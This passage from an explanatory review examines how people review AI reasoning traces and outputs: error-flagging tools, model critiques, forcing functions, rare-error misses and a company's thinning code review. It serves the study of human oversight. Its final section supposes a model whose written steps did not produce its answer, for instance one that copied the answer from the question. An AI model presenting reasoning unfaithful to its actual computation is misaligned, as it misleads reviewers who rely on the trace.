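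Zhou and colleagues' readers rated the flow diagram highest and also did best with it, but ratings and performance did not go together in Wang and colleagues' study. This conflict may also be real, and the tasks may explain it. The arithmetic students had to find errors, so a display that exposed errors helped them succeed. The puzzle solvers wanted help with an answer, and every error they found meant that the help had failed. Reviewers who sign off outputs have to find errors, as the students did, but they may feel more like the puzzle solvers, particularly if rejecting an output means more work for them.

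## Long reasoning traces and automatic error flags

The arithmetic solutions that Zhou and colleagues tested had four to seven steps, and participants needed about a minute to judge each one. Models trained to reason at length before answering write much more. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) split 13 traces from DeltaBench, a collection of long model-written traces, into 2,030 sentences, an average of 156 per trace. Few people would read all of that with equal care, so the researchers built ReasonDiag, a system that automatically flags suspicious sentences and draws the connections between them. Flags can help a reader find an error quickly, but most of ReasonDiag's flags are wrong, and it misses some errors.

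### What changes after a hundred steps

The longer a trace is, the more likely a reader is to object wrongly to at least one step. A reader who wrongly objects to 1% of sound steps will raise a false alarm on about 5% of sound five-step traces but about 60% of sound 90-step traces, if the mistakes are independent. To approve more sound long traces, this reader must either judge steps more accurately or object less readily, and objecting less readily means missing more errors.

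In long traces, models also revise earlier steps. In the bathroom floor example, a model might write that 60 inches is 6 feet, calculate an area of 60 square feet, and then add "Wait, a foot has 12 inches, so the width is 5 feet". The usual convention of marking the first wrong step would still flag the bad conversion, even though the model has withdrawn it and it no longer affects the answer. A model can also correct the width and then use 6 feet again forty lines later. The reader has to know both whether a statement is wrong and whether later steps still depend on it.

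*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which covers models that use software tools to carry out long tasks, distinguishes two ways errors spread. Contamination means that a wrong result stays in use, and a cascade means that one error affects several later events. The 6 feet causes contamination if the model uses it to calculate the area, and a cascade if the error also affects the number of tiles, the cost and the delivery weight.

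Before building ReasonDiag, Chen and colleagues asked nine experienced users to find the errors in a long faulty trace. Several complained about its length and repetition. Four had trouble connecting conclusions to their premises where the model had corrected itself, branched or jumped ahead.

The same paper reports that in March 2026 the chat products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI showed only a summary of the trace, while those of DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral showed the raw text. ReasonDiag can also process a summary with enough steps, but it can't check a step that the summary leaves out.

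### How ReasonDiag decides what to flag

ReasonDiag first splits the trace into sentences and treats each one as a step. GPT-5 labels the role of every sentence, such as planning, calculating, recalling a fact, expressing doubt or giving the final answer. It also marks which sentences make a checkable claim, such as "Paris is the capital of France" but not "Let us consider this approach". In the 13 test traces, 1,171 of the 2,030 sentences were checkable.

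In the next stage, GPT-5 lists the premises of each checkable sentence, meaning the earlier sentences it directly relies on. For each one, GPT-5 receives the question and everything written before that sentence. In an earlier study, this method found 90% of the premises. A missed premise can cause problems in the later logic check, which needs the complete list.

The paper illustrates the two checks with a question about how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The trace gives the launch year as 1992, but the telescope was launched in 1990. To check facts, ReasonDiag uses an open-source program called Loki, which breaks a claim into small queries, searches the web and sorts the results into supporting, refuting and irrelevant evidence. ReasonDiag also flags the sentence if the sources conflict or the search finds nothing. The researchers chose this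 rule to miss as few errors as possible, although it produces more false flags.

The next sentence in the trace sets up the calculation 2025 − 1992. This follows from the wrong launch year, so the sentence should pass the logic check even though it leads to a wrong answer. For this check, a language model translates the sentence and its premises into formal logic and then into code for Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formal statements can all be true together. The solver is reliable about the formulas it receives, but the language model may have misread the sentence when it wrote them.

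The usual way to test whether a conclusion follows is to have the solver check if the premises could be true while the conclusion is false. This test is so strict that it rejects a correct conversion from "The width is 60 inches" to "The width is 5 feet" unless the translation includes the fact that a foot has 12 inches. Chen and colleagues accept such rejections because they want users to see every possible gap in the logic.

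However, their description of the test is puzzling. They write that a gap makes the formulas unsatisfiable, meaning the formulas cannot all be true together, whereas in the usual test a gap has the opposite result. This may be a wording error. But if the program checks only whether the premises and the conclusion are compatible, it would catch contradictions and miss unsupported leaps.

### Following an error through the diagrams

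ReasonDiag displays its results in two linked diagrams beside the original text. The overview is a horizontal line with a dot for every step. Red arcs run forward from a flagged step to the later steps that use it, and grey arcs run back from an expression of doubt to the step it concerns. Filters hide less important steps.

The section diagram groups the steps under short headings. A green circle with a red outline marks a step that passed the checks but depends on one that failed. The subtraction in the Hubble example would have this marking. Clicking on a flagged step opens the evidence if the error is factual, or the list of premises if it is logical.

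One participant, a mathematics student, used the diagrams to examine a calculation with 97 steps. She filtered the overview to find the final answer, saw from its red outline that it depended on an error, and followed the red path back to the source. The model had borrowed from the thousands digit in a subtraction without reducing it. She also noticed flagged steps that had no long red arcs and were followed by several expressions of doubt. At these points the model had reached an impossible value, such as a digit equal to 10, and had gone back to change earlier digits. The diagram helped her distinguish these errors, which the model had dealt with, from the one that reached the answer.

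A doctoral student in machine learning examined a trace in which a model had to find the Yankees player with the most walks in the 1977 baseball season. The model first gave a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure" and later repeated it as fact without new evidence. It also collected figures for another player, Roy White, but never compared them with the rest. Someone who reads only the end of such a trace sees a confident statement and can't tell that it began as a guess.

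### What the flags are worth

To test the flags, ten annotators labelled the 1,171 checkable sentences, and one of the researchers settled the remaining disagreements. ReasonDiag flagged 80.1% of the wrong sentences (recall), and 30.6% of its flags were right (precision). GPT-5 alone, with a prompt that asked for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence, had a recall of 65.8% and a precision of 43.2%. With a second prompt, adapted from DeltaBench, its recall was only 4.1%.

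About seven in ten of ReasonDiag's flags are therefore wrong, and one error in five has no flag. The table applies the two sets of scores to a hypothetical trace with 90 checkable sentences, ten of them wrong.

| | ReasonDiag | GPT-5 with a yes-or-no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences flagged | 26 | 15 |
| Errors flagged | 8.0 | 6.6 |
| Sound sentences flagged | 18 | 8.7 |
| Errors left unflagged | 2.0 | 3.4 |
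| Share of unflagged sentences that are wrong | 3.1% | 4.6% |

ReasonDiag's flags are informative. In this example, 31% of flagged sentences are wrong, compared with 11% of all sentences and 3% of unflagged ones. But for each additional error it finds over the simple prompt, ReasonDiag adds six or seven false flags. Chen and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is worthwhile because readers can check a false flag quickly but may have to search the whole trace for an unflagged error. This holds as long as readers can recognize false flags and continue to take the others seriously.

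The averages also hide large differences between traces. The researchers calculated precision and recall for each of the 13 traces and then averaged the results, so a short trace counts as much as a long one. ReasonDiag's precision ranged from 0.05 to 0.79. It averaged a little over 0.4 in the eight shorter traces, but about 0.11 in the five with more than 100 checkable sentences, which means almost nine in ten flags were wrong. The simple prompt averaged about 0.32 on the same five. Five traces is a small sample, but people most need help with long traces.

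In two of these long traces, an early mistake by ReasonDiag seems to have spread through its flags, just as a model's mistake spreads through a trace. One trace contains the statement that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers (numbers of the form 1 + 2 + … + n). This is true for positive integers, for example 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 − 3, but ReasonDiag mistook a related claim from its web search for a refutation. It then flagged a run of 18 sentences that depended on the statement, and another run in the same trace covered 98. Calculating back from the rounded scores, roughly 130 of the trace's 150 checkable sentences were flagged, of which about ten were wrong, so the flags were hardly more useful than none.

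Inherited flags of this kind made up 44.48% of all false flags. Chen and colleagues expect readers to trace a run of them back to its source and dismiss them all at once, but a reader who doesn't know the rule about triangular numbers cannot dismiss them. Even if readers dismissed every inherited flag, about 55% of the false flags would remain.

Two features of the test limit what it shows about sign-off. Every trace contained errors, so the test did not measure how many flags an error-free trace would receive. The annotators also counted errors that the model later corrected, so ReasonDiag gets credit for flagging them, although a person deciding whether to accept the answer may not need those flags.

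### Ratings and edited answers

Chen and colleagues then had 16 people use ReasonDiag on two faulty traces and interviewed them. On seven-point scales, participants rated it 6.25 on average for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether a solution was correct. They gave it a lower rating, 5.44, for how clearly it showed the spread of errors, and one said that once many lines crossed, it was impossible to tell which step connected to which. The researchers conclude that ReasonDiag helps users find errors better than plain text does, but they report no count of the errors participants found and had no comparison group that read plain text.

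Other tools let readers change a trace as well as inspect it. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which turns a trace into an editable tree of topics. Hippo also pauses where the model has assumed something about the user, such as a budget, and prompts the user to reply. *Vis-CoT* (Pather, Krasniqi and colleagues, 2025) draws the trace as a graph in which the reader can flag a step, delete it with everything that follows from it, or add a new step from which the model continues. *ReasonGraph* (Li, Shareghi and Collier, 2025) draws flowcharts for six styles of reasoning and supports over fifty models, but readers cannot edit the steps.

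| Tool | What the reader can do | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | Follow flags from the answer back to a suspect step | Accuracy of the flags without readers, and ratings by 16 users |
| Hippo | Edit a tree of topics and answer the model's questions | Ratings by 16 users |
| ReasonGraph | View the reasoning as a flowchart | Ratings of the software |
| Vis-CoT | Flag, delete or add steps and have the model continue | Accuracy of final answers, time, usability and trust |

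None of these measurements is the share of errors that readers caught. Hippo's 16 participants worked on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend who eats your food, so there was no wrong answer to catch. They felt that they understood the reasoning better with Hippo than with a version that let them edit plain text (6.44 against 5.19 out of 7), and they felt more aware of its assumptions (6.25 against 4.69). Their caution towards the final answer did not change significantly. Seven people felt more cautious with Hippo and seven felt less so. One participant explained that after working on the reasoning, they trusted the response to match their feedback. This trust may be reasonable for personal advice, but it could lead someone reviewing an output for sign-off to skip the last check.

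Li, Shareghi and Collier claim that ReasonGraph, which draws a model's reasoning as a flowchart, "improves error identification in logical processes". Their evaluation asked users to rate qualities such as appearance and speed from 1 to 5. The 4.9 score for "accuracy" describes how correctly the software reads and draws the model's output, not how accurately people find errors in it. For long traces, each box contains a summary of a step, so a wrong detail may not appear in the flowchart.

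Only Pather and colleagues report performance figures. With Vis-CoT, the share of correct final answers rose from 74.8% to 91.7% on grade-school mathematics, from 79.5% to 94.1% on questions that need several implicit steps, and from 68% to 92% on planning tasks. In one example, the model correctly counts 98 legs on a farmer's cows and chickens, then adds two for the farmer. The user deletes that step, and the answer returns to 98.

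If the figures come from the same problems, users and model together repaired at least two thirds of the wrong mathematics answers. This is a gain in correction, which participants could also achieve by solving the problem themselves and typing in the result as a new step. The model may also have avoided the error when it continued from an earlier point. The paper does not report how often users deleted sound steps or left wrong ones in place, or how many problems the 24 participants worked on. Some entries in its reference list also name the wrong authors, so the results need independent confirmation.

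*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) measured whether people found errors made by a computer-use agent (a model that operates a computer for its user). Participants missed small but important errors in a long list of the agent's steps. The researchers then designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate. Ratings alone would have made the new interface look like a clear success.

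### Critiques written by models

A critique explains what may be wrong with an output, so it gives the reader more to check than a red mark does. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested critiques on summaries of stories and articles. Some of the summaries were written by people to mislead, with a flaw that was hard to detect. Other people then listed as many flaws as they could, without help or with eight critiques from a model that they could copy, edit or ignore.

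Readers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% of the time without them. Each figure has a standard error of about five points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Readers with critiques were not much less accurate. The people who wrote the misleading summaries accepted 71% of the flaws these readers listed as valid, compared with 73% for readers without critiques. But readers with critiques listed more flaws overall, so the number of valid flaws per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, and the number of invalid ones, calculated from these rates, rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

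OpenAI later applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to comment on short programs written by ChatGPT. Most of its training material came from contractors who inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described them as if they had found them in a review. They had to check that an existing critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find. In one example, a program is supposed to open files only inside the folder "/safedir" but checks just the beginning of the path. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass.

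The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but they caught far fewer of the inserted bugs than the model did. The researchers attribute this mainly to the shorter reviews written by people working alone, and add that reviewers sometimes didn't know the software libraries involved.

Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than people working alone. Their reviews contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own but were no more complete. The reviewers contributed mainly by removing false claims and seldom added problems the model had not mentioned.

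McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that one annotator had rated "flawless". When the critic claimed to find a problem, a second person who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's quality. Without critiques, second annotators gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If the flagged answers were worse on average, that could explain part of the difference even if reviewers never read a critique. About three in four of the critic's flags did not lead the second person to a serious problem.

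Both critique experiments used models that are now well out of date. Current critics probably find more errors, but the outputs they check also contain subtler ones. Palod and colleagues tested a more recent form of machine critique in 2026, a text with arguments for and against each answer, but it included objections to every answer, right or wrong. A critic that flags wrong answers more often than right ones gives the reader better evidence, to a degree that depends on its precision and recall.

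### Where nothing is flagged

Flags and critiques may also change how people read the rest of the text. If a system has marked six sentences in red, a reader may assume that the other 84 were checked and found correct. The critique experiments by Saunders and colleagues offer some indirect evidence of this. Assisted readers listed about 50% more flaws in total than unassisted readers, but the flaws they took from the model were about as many as unassisted readers found altogether. They must therefore have written only about half as many of their own. They may have searched less, or the model may have already listed the flaws they would have found. Assisted readers also found slightly more flaws that were both valid and "novel" (0.24 per summary against 0.18). If "novel" means missing from the model's list, people kept looking, but the difference is within the margin of error.

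The same two explanations could account for why people in McAleese and colleagues' teams rarely added comments. Neither experiment separately measured how often people caught flaws that the model had missed.

Recent work on coding agents concerns a related problem, in which a program's visible failure acts as the flag. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people supervised an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty with no visible sign. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites what appears to be the same experiment and reports that people were confident while missing the silent faults, because they had run general checks instead of tests that could have exposed the specific defect. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules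 of thumb, not full review. People who work this way are likely to use their few checks on whatever a system flags. But the coding experiment doesn't show that flags cause people to neglect unflagged errors, because silent faults would be harder to find than visible ones under any conditions.

The harm from such neglect depends on how well the reader would have done alone. Suppose a reader confirms 90% of the errors that ReasonDiag flags and looks at nothing else. Because ReasonDiag's recall is 0.801, this reader finds about 72% of all errors. That is an improvement for someone who would have found half of them in a long unmarked trace, but a reader who would have found 80% does worse unless they also catch about 40% of the unflagged errors. Flags could therefore help a tired or inexperienced reviewer and harm a careful one who starts to rely on them.

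An experiment could measure the effect by giving three groups the same trace with the same unflagged error. The first group would see no flags, and the second would see flags on other steps, some right and some wrong. If the second group found the unflagged error less often than the first, the flags would have drawn attention away from it. The third group would see the same flags as the second, with a note that the system misses one error in five, to test whether a warning is enough to keep people reading the unflagged steps. The experiment would also need some traces without errors, since a warning might make people object to more steps, including correct ones.

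## The cost of checking, and errors that are rare

A reviewer who can find an error may still not look for it. Checking takes time on every output but helps only when the output is wrong and the reviewer notices. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never clicked a source link. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on model outputs without verifying them. Some of these people were probably careless, but others may have judged, rightly or wrongly, that checking was not worth their time.

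### When a check pays

Suppose that a check takes t minutes and that the error share is p. The reviewer's hit rate is h (H in the earlier formulas), and every missed error costs L minutes of later work. A check then saves p·h·L minutes on average, so it pays if

p·h·L > t

Zhou and colleagues' participants took about a minute per solution. They located the wrong step 66% of the time in plain text and 85% of the time in the flow diagram, which can serve as rough values of h. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a one-minute check with h = 66% is worthwhile only if each missed error wastes more than 1 / (0.01 × 0.66), or about 152 minutes. With h = 85%, the threshold falls to about 118 minutes. The share of wrong outputs has a much larger effect than the display. If 10% of outputs were wrong, the thresholds would be about 15 and 12 minutes.

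Long traces raise the threshold because t grows with length. The traces that Chen and colleagues used to test ReasonDiag averaged 156 sentences. At ten seconds per sentence, reading one takes 26 minutes. With p = 1% and h = 85%, checking is worthwhile only if a missed error would waste more than about 51 hours of work.

False alarms also raise the threshold. If F is the false-alarm rate and someone spends C minutes on each false alarm, the right-hand side of the condition becomes t + (1 − p)·F·C. With F = 8% and C = 10 minutes, the threshold rises from 118 minutes to about 211.

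The same condition may also give different answers for the reviewer and the organisation. Suppose a missed error loses the organisation 200 minutes but means only a 20-minute conversation for the reviewer. With p = 1% and h = 66%, a one-minute check is worthwhile for the organisation but not for the reviewer. Reviewers also have to guess p, and after a long run of correct outputs they may guess too low.

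Some people say they weigh the stakes. In *Calibrated Trust*, 11% of participants reported adjusting their trust to the situation, and one of them trusted the model completely when a mistake didn't matter but only "70-80%" when the answer had to be correct. The survey did not measure whether such people catch more errors.

### Cheaper checks and over-trust

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond to how much effort checking takes and how much they gain from it. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. These participants could check a suggestion by following the route,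 without solving the maze.

The highlighted route made no reliable difference to over-trust in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares, but it reduced over-trust in mazes of 50 × 50. This fits the idea that people over-trust less when checking takes less effort. The route saves most of the time needed to solve a large maze, but it saves little in a small one, which is quick to solve anyway.

Other participants saw the route as a list of words, such as "left, up, right". The list contained the same information as the highlights, but readers had to trace it onto the maze, so the two explanations were, in Larkin and Simon's terms, informationally but not computationally equivalent. Participants with the list accepted more wrong suggestions than those with highlights, and about as many as those with no explanation.

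The display that made errors most obvious turned the route blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who used it accepted none of the wrong suggestions. Each person seems to have seen three, for a total of 45 judgments, so the true rate of over-trust could still be around 6%. This display has limited practical relevance, because software that can find the illegal move could reject the suggestion without a human reader. People who review reasoning traces are most useful for steps that software cannot check.

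Vasconcelos and colleagues also varied the reward. They gave 114 people a bonus of either one cent or 50 cents for each correct answer in a large maze. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was higher. About a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, so perfect checking would add at most 12.5 cents per maze on average with the high bonus and a quarter of a cent with the low one. At the study's basic pay of 20 cents a minute, people would earn those amounts in about 37 seconds and less than one second. Money was not the only motive, since the people who saw the route turn blue had no bonus and still rejected every wrong suggestion.

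Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue more broadly that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. They compare a good explanation to a certificate in computer science, a proposed solution that is much quicker to check than to find. For example, colouring a large network with three colours so that no linked points match can take a very long time, but anyone can check a finished colouring by looking at each link once. Many explanations in earlier research only listed the features that most influenced a prediction, such as the words that made a model call a review negative. Such a list describes how the model reached its answer but does not let the reader check whether that answer is correct.

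To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 comparisons from earlier studies of whether a person and an AI together did better than either did alone. The team did better in five comparisons where the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. It did not do better in 21 others, where the explanation did not allow verification. In the remaining three, the team did better, but it also did so when people saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence. The pattern is strong, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable, and they could see the results when they did so. The standard is also demanding, since an explanation could reduce over-trust without making the team better than both the person and the AI alone.

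The maze results suggest that a check must be possible and also take little effort compared with the alternatives. The highlighted route let people verify suggestions in the medium-sized mazes too, but over-trust didn't fall reliably there. The effort required also depends on the reader. Most adults can test "60 inches is 6 feet" in a second or two, but Palod and colleagues' school leavers could not easily test the symmetry rule in the integral problem. The same trace can therefore let one reviewer verify an answer while doing little more than reassure another.

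Fok and Weld also point out that verification may work in only one direction. A legal route proves that an exit can be reached, but an illegal one does not prove that the exit is unreachable. Similarly, a reviewer who finds a wrong step knows the argument fails, but the answer may still be right, as in Sun and colleagues' example about Miami.

### Answering first, or waiting

A different approach is to use cognitive forcing functions, which make people think before they can accept an answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them with 199 online participants. The first required people to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their answer. The second made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

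The task was to look at a photograph of a meal, pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and replace it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. The simulated AI overlooked the right ingredient in a quarter of the photographs. The table shows results for the first choice, which ingredient to remove. The middle column covers people who saw the suggestion and its explanation at once.

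| | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing measures reduced over-trust, but people using them still did much worse on these photographs than people who had no AI. This is surprising for the group that chose an answer without help before seeing the AI's suggestion. The three measures did not differ significantly, so many people in that group probably gave up a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion.

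Across all photographs, the forcing measures did not improve accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing measures were right about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. That gap may be due to chance. If it is real, the measures would lower overall accuracy when AI errors are rare. If the AI were wrong in 1% of cases, for example, accuracy would fall from about 71% to 67%, although people would catch more of the AI's mistakes. An organisation would accept that only if missing an error did much more harm than rejecting a correct answer.

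The measures also make checking slower. A 30-second wait turns a one-minute check into a 90-second one, so the hit rate would have to rise by half, for example from 50% to 75%, to catch as many errors per minute as before. Answering first can take as long as doing the whole task.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-trust the most. The group averages support this only for complexity, which people rated 2.95 out of 5 with forcing measures and 2.64 without. Trust (3.72 against 3.91) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) did not differ significantly. However, people who trusted or liked the system more did worse when it was wrong.

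Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share who picked the right ingredient rose by almost the same amount in both groups, from 8% to 29% among these people and from 9% to 26% among the rest. The groups differed more on the full decision, which included choosing the best replacement. The share who got this right rose from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, and only the larger increase was significant.

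The groups in Sun and colleagues' experiment were too small to show whether a delay or a button affects acceptance of a language model's answers. In the Graphionale experiment, everyone answered each puzzle alone first and some still accepted wrong answers, so committing to an answer does not eliminate over-trust. Testing whether it reduces over-trust of a language model would need a comparison group that sees the model's answer first.

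### Why people miss rare errors

The values of h in the calculations above come from an experiment in which nine in ten solutions were wrong. They may be too high for a reviewer who rarely meets an error, because people miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that these people missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

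*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Each compared a condition in which 1–30% of displays contained a target with one in which 40–60% did. People were much less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Their criterion rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity hardly changed. Professionals such as radiologists and airport security officers did not differ reliably from novices.

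The true shift may be smaller. Small studies reported larger shifts than big ones, which can happen when journals are more likely to publish striking results. Also, fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

If the hypothetical reviewer with H = 85% and F = 8% becomes more reluctant to object, so that c rises from 0.18 to 0.8 while d' stays the same, the hit rate falls to 66% and the false-alarm rate to 2.2%. In 1,000 traces with ten errors, the reviewer now misses 3.4 errors instead of 1.5 but raises about 21 false alarms instead of 79, so the total number of mistakes falls from about 81 to 25. When errors are rare, this reluctance is therefore sensible for someone who wants to be right as often as possible, but it is harmful if a missed error is far worse than a false alarm.

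When errors are rare, people may also stop searching sooner. Caruso and colleagues describe a leading theory that includes a second threshold for how long someone searches before deciding that nothing is there. A reviewer who lowers this threshold may approve a long trace without reading the later steps.

The frequency of each kind of target also affects detection. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer might likewise catch common arithmetic slips but overlook a rarer error, such as an invented theorem.

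All of this evidence comes from people looking at images, so it does not show how large the effect is for reasoning traces. The display experiments in earlier sections do not show this either, because errors were common in all of them and none tested the same material with rare errors.

There are reasons to expect a similar effect when people check reasoning traces. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* reports that breast cancer affects three or four in every 1,000 women screened. It also points out that screening differs from older vigilance tasks with brief signals, because the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A reasoning trace also stays in view while someone checks it.

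But the result could depend on feedback, which reviewers at work seldom get. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion shifted more when people learned after each display whether they had been right. In some classification tasks without feedback, rarity has the opposite effect, and people start to count borderline cases as targets. Reviewers who hardly ever see a real error might likewise start objecting to clumsy wording or unusual but valid steps. Detecting a wrong step involves both searching and classifying, so it is hard to predict which effect would be stronger.

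### Haste, wandering attention and fatigue

Some misses may come from answering too quickly. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous response. Some had apparently seen the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. This suggests giving reviewers a short period after sign-off to withdraw an approval.

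Other remedies have been less successful. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven earlier attempts, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. Planting errors among a reviewer's work would use the same principle. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned larger rewards, but rarity had a stronger effect than reward. A bonus for finding errors might therefore offset only part of the prevalence effect.

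In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. They studied 60 people who searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of displays.

This explanation does not fit easily with a pure change of criterion. If the hypothetical reviewer approves 22% of traces without taking them in, the hit rate again falls from 85% to 66%, but the false-alarm rate falls only to 6.2%, and sensitivity (d') drops from 2.44 to about 1.96. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable drop in sensitivity, although their average leaves room for a small one. Both causes may contribute. Telling reviewers to object more readily would help with a strict criterion but would do little for traces they haven't taken in.

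Fatigue is a separate problem from mind-wandering, which can begin in the first few minutes of a task. The most relevant evidence is Stanislaw and Todorov's observation that factory inspectors' hit rates often fall during a shift. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study judged ten solutions in about ten minutes, so their hit rates don't show how well a person reads in the third hour. Fatigue might also slow each check, which would raise t while h falls.

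### Review volume in a software company

Software teams provide field evidence on what happens when the amount to check grows faster than the number of reviewers. Developers submit code changes as pull requests, which colleagues normally review before someone merges them into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

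By April 2026, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as attributable to AI. Since early 2025, the number of pull requests had multiplied by 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines. If medians are a fair guide to the total, each reviewer would have had to read roughly three and a half times as much code as before to review everything.

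The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment as before.

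The volume of pull requests also grew, so the percentages alone don't show how the counts changed. If the percentages and volumes cover the same months, about nine times as many pull requests went without any human review as before. The number with a human comment also rose, by about two thirds, even though their share fell. A reviewer who approved without commenting may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong.

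The condition suggests that a team in this position should first check the outputs with the largest p·h·L per minute of checking. Suppose that 2% of changes are faulty and a reviewer catches half of them. A 20-minute check of payment code, where a fault results in 6,000 lost minutes, saves 60 minutes on average. A one-minute check of a help page, where a fault results in 30 lost minutes, saves only 0.3 minutes on average. He et al. similarly advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to monitor the code that people no longer read.

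The company's usual measures of quality showed little change. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although they report in a footnote that it fell from 91% to 85%. Even a flat merge rate would be weak evidence about the quality of review, because it measures how many changes reviewers accept, not how many of those are faulty. If 10 of 100 changes are faulty and reviewers stop seven of them along with two sound ones, they merge 91, of which three are faulty. If 20 are faulty and reviewers stop eight of them along with one sound one, they again merge 91, but 12 are faulty. He and colleagues make the same general point, that a merge rate means something different once review has become more lenient.

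Reverts, which undo an earlier change, are better evidence because they happen after the merge. Their share of all pull requests fell slightly. Developers who made AI-labelled changes were also no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within two weeks than to open a new feature. These results make a sudden, obvious collapse in quality unlikely. But developers revert a change only if they notice the fault and prefer undoing the change to repairing it. The measures also miss faults that take months to appear and code that becomes harder to maintain.

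Although revert rates stayed stable, He and colleagues estimate that, given the amount of AI use in April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Revert rates could also have stayed stable while people caught a smaller share of faults, if the automated reviewers caught what people missed or the AI tools made fewer mistakes. The company could measure how well people were reviewing by asking experienced engineers to re-examine a random sample of silently approved changes and count the faults.

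## What the written reasoning cannot show

Even with enough time and a good display, a reviewer can judge only the written reasoning. A reviewer who approves an answer and its trace may seem to vouch for three things: that the answer is right, that each step is valid, and that these steps produced the answer. The reviewer can check the first two by reading, calculating and looking things up. The third is a claim about the model's computation, and it can be false even if every step in the trace is correct.

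### Three claims that come apart

The 50-square-foot bathroom floor can illustrate how each of the three claims can hold when the other two fail. In the last row, only the third claim fails.

| What happens | Answer is right | Steps are valid | Steps produced the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 3 gives the width as 6 feet, but step 5 multiplies 5 × 10 and gets 50 | Yes | No | No |
| All five steps are sound and end in 50, but the model then answers 60 | No | Yes | No |
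| Step 3 gives the width as 6 feet, and the model uses the 6 to get 60 | No | No | Yes |
| All five steps are sound and end in 50, but the model copied the 50 from a note in the question | Yes | Yes | No |

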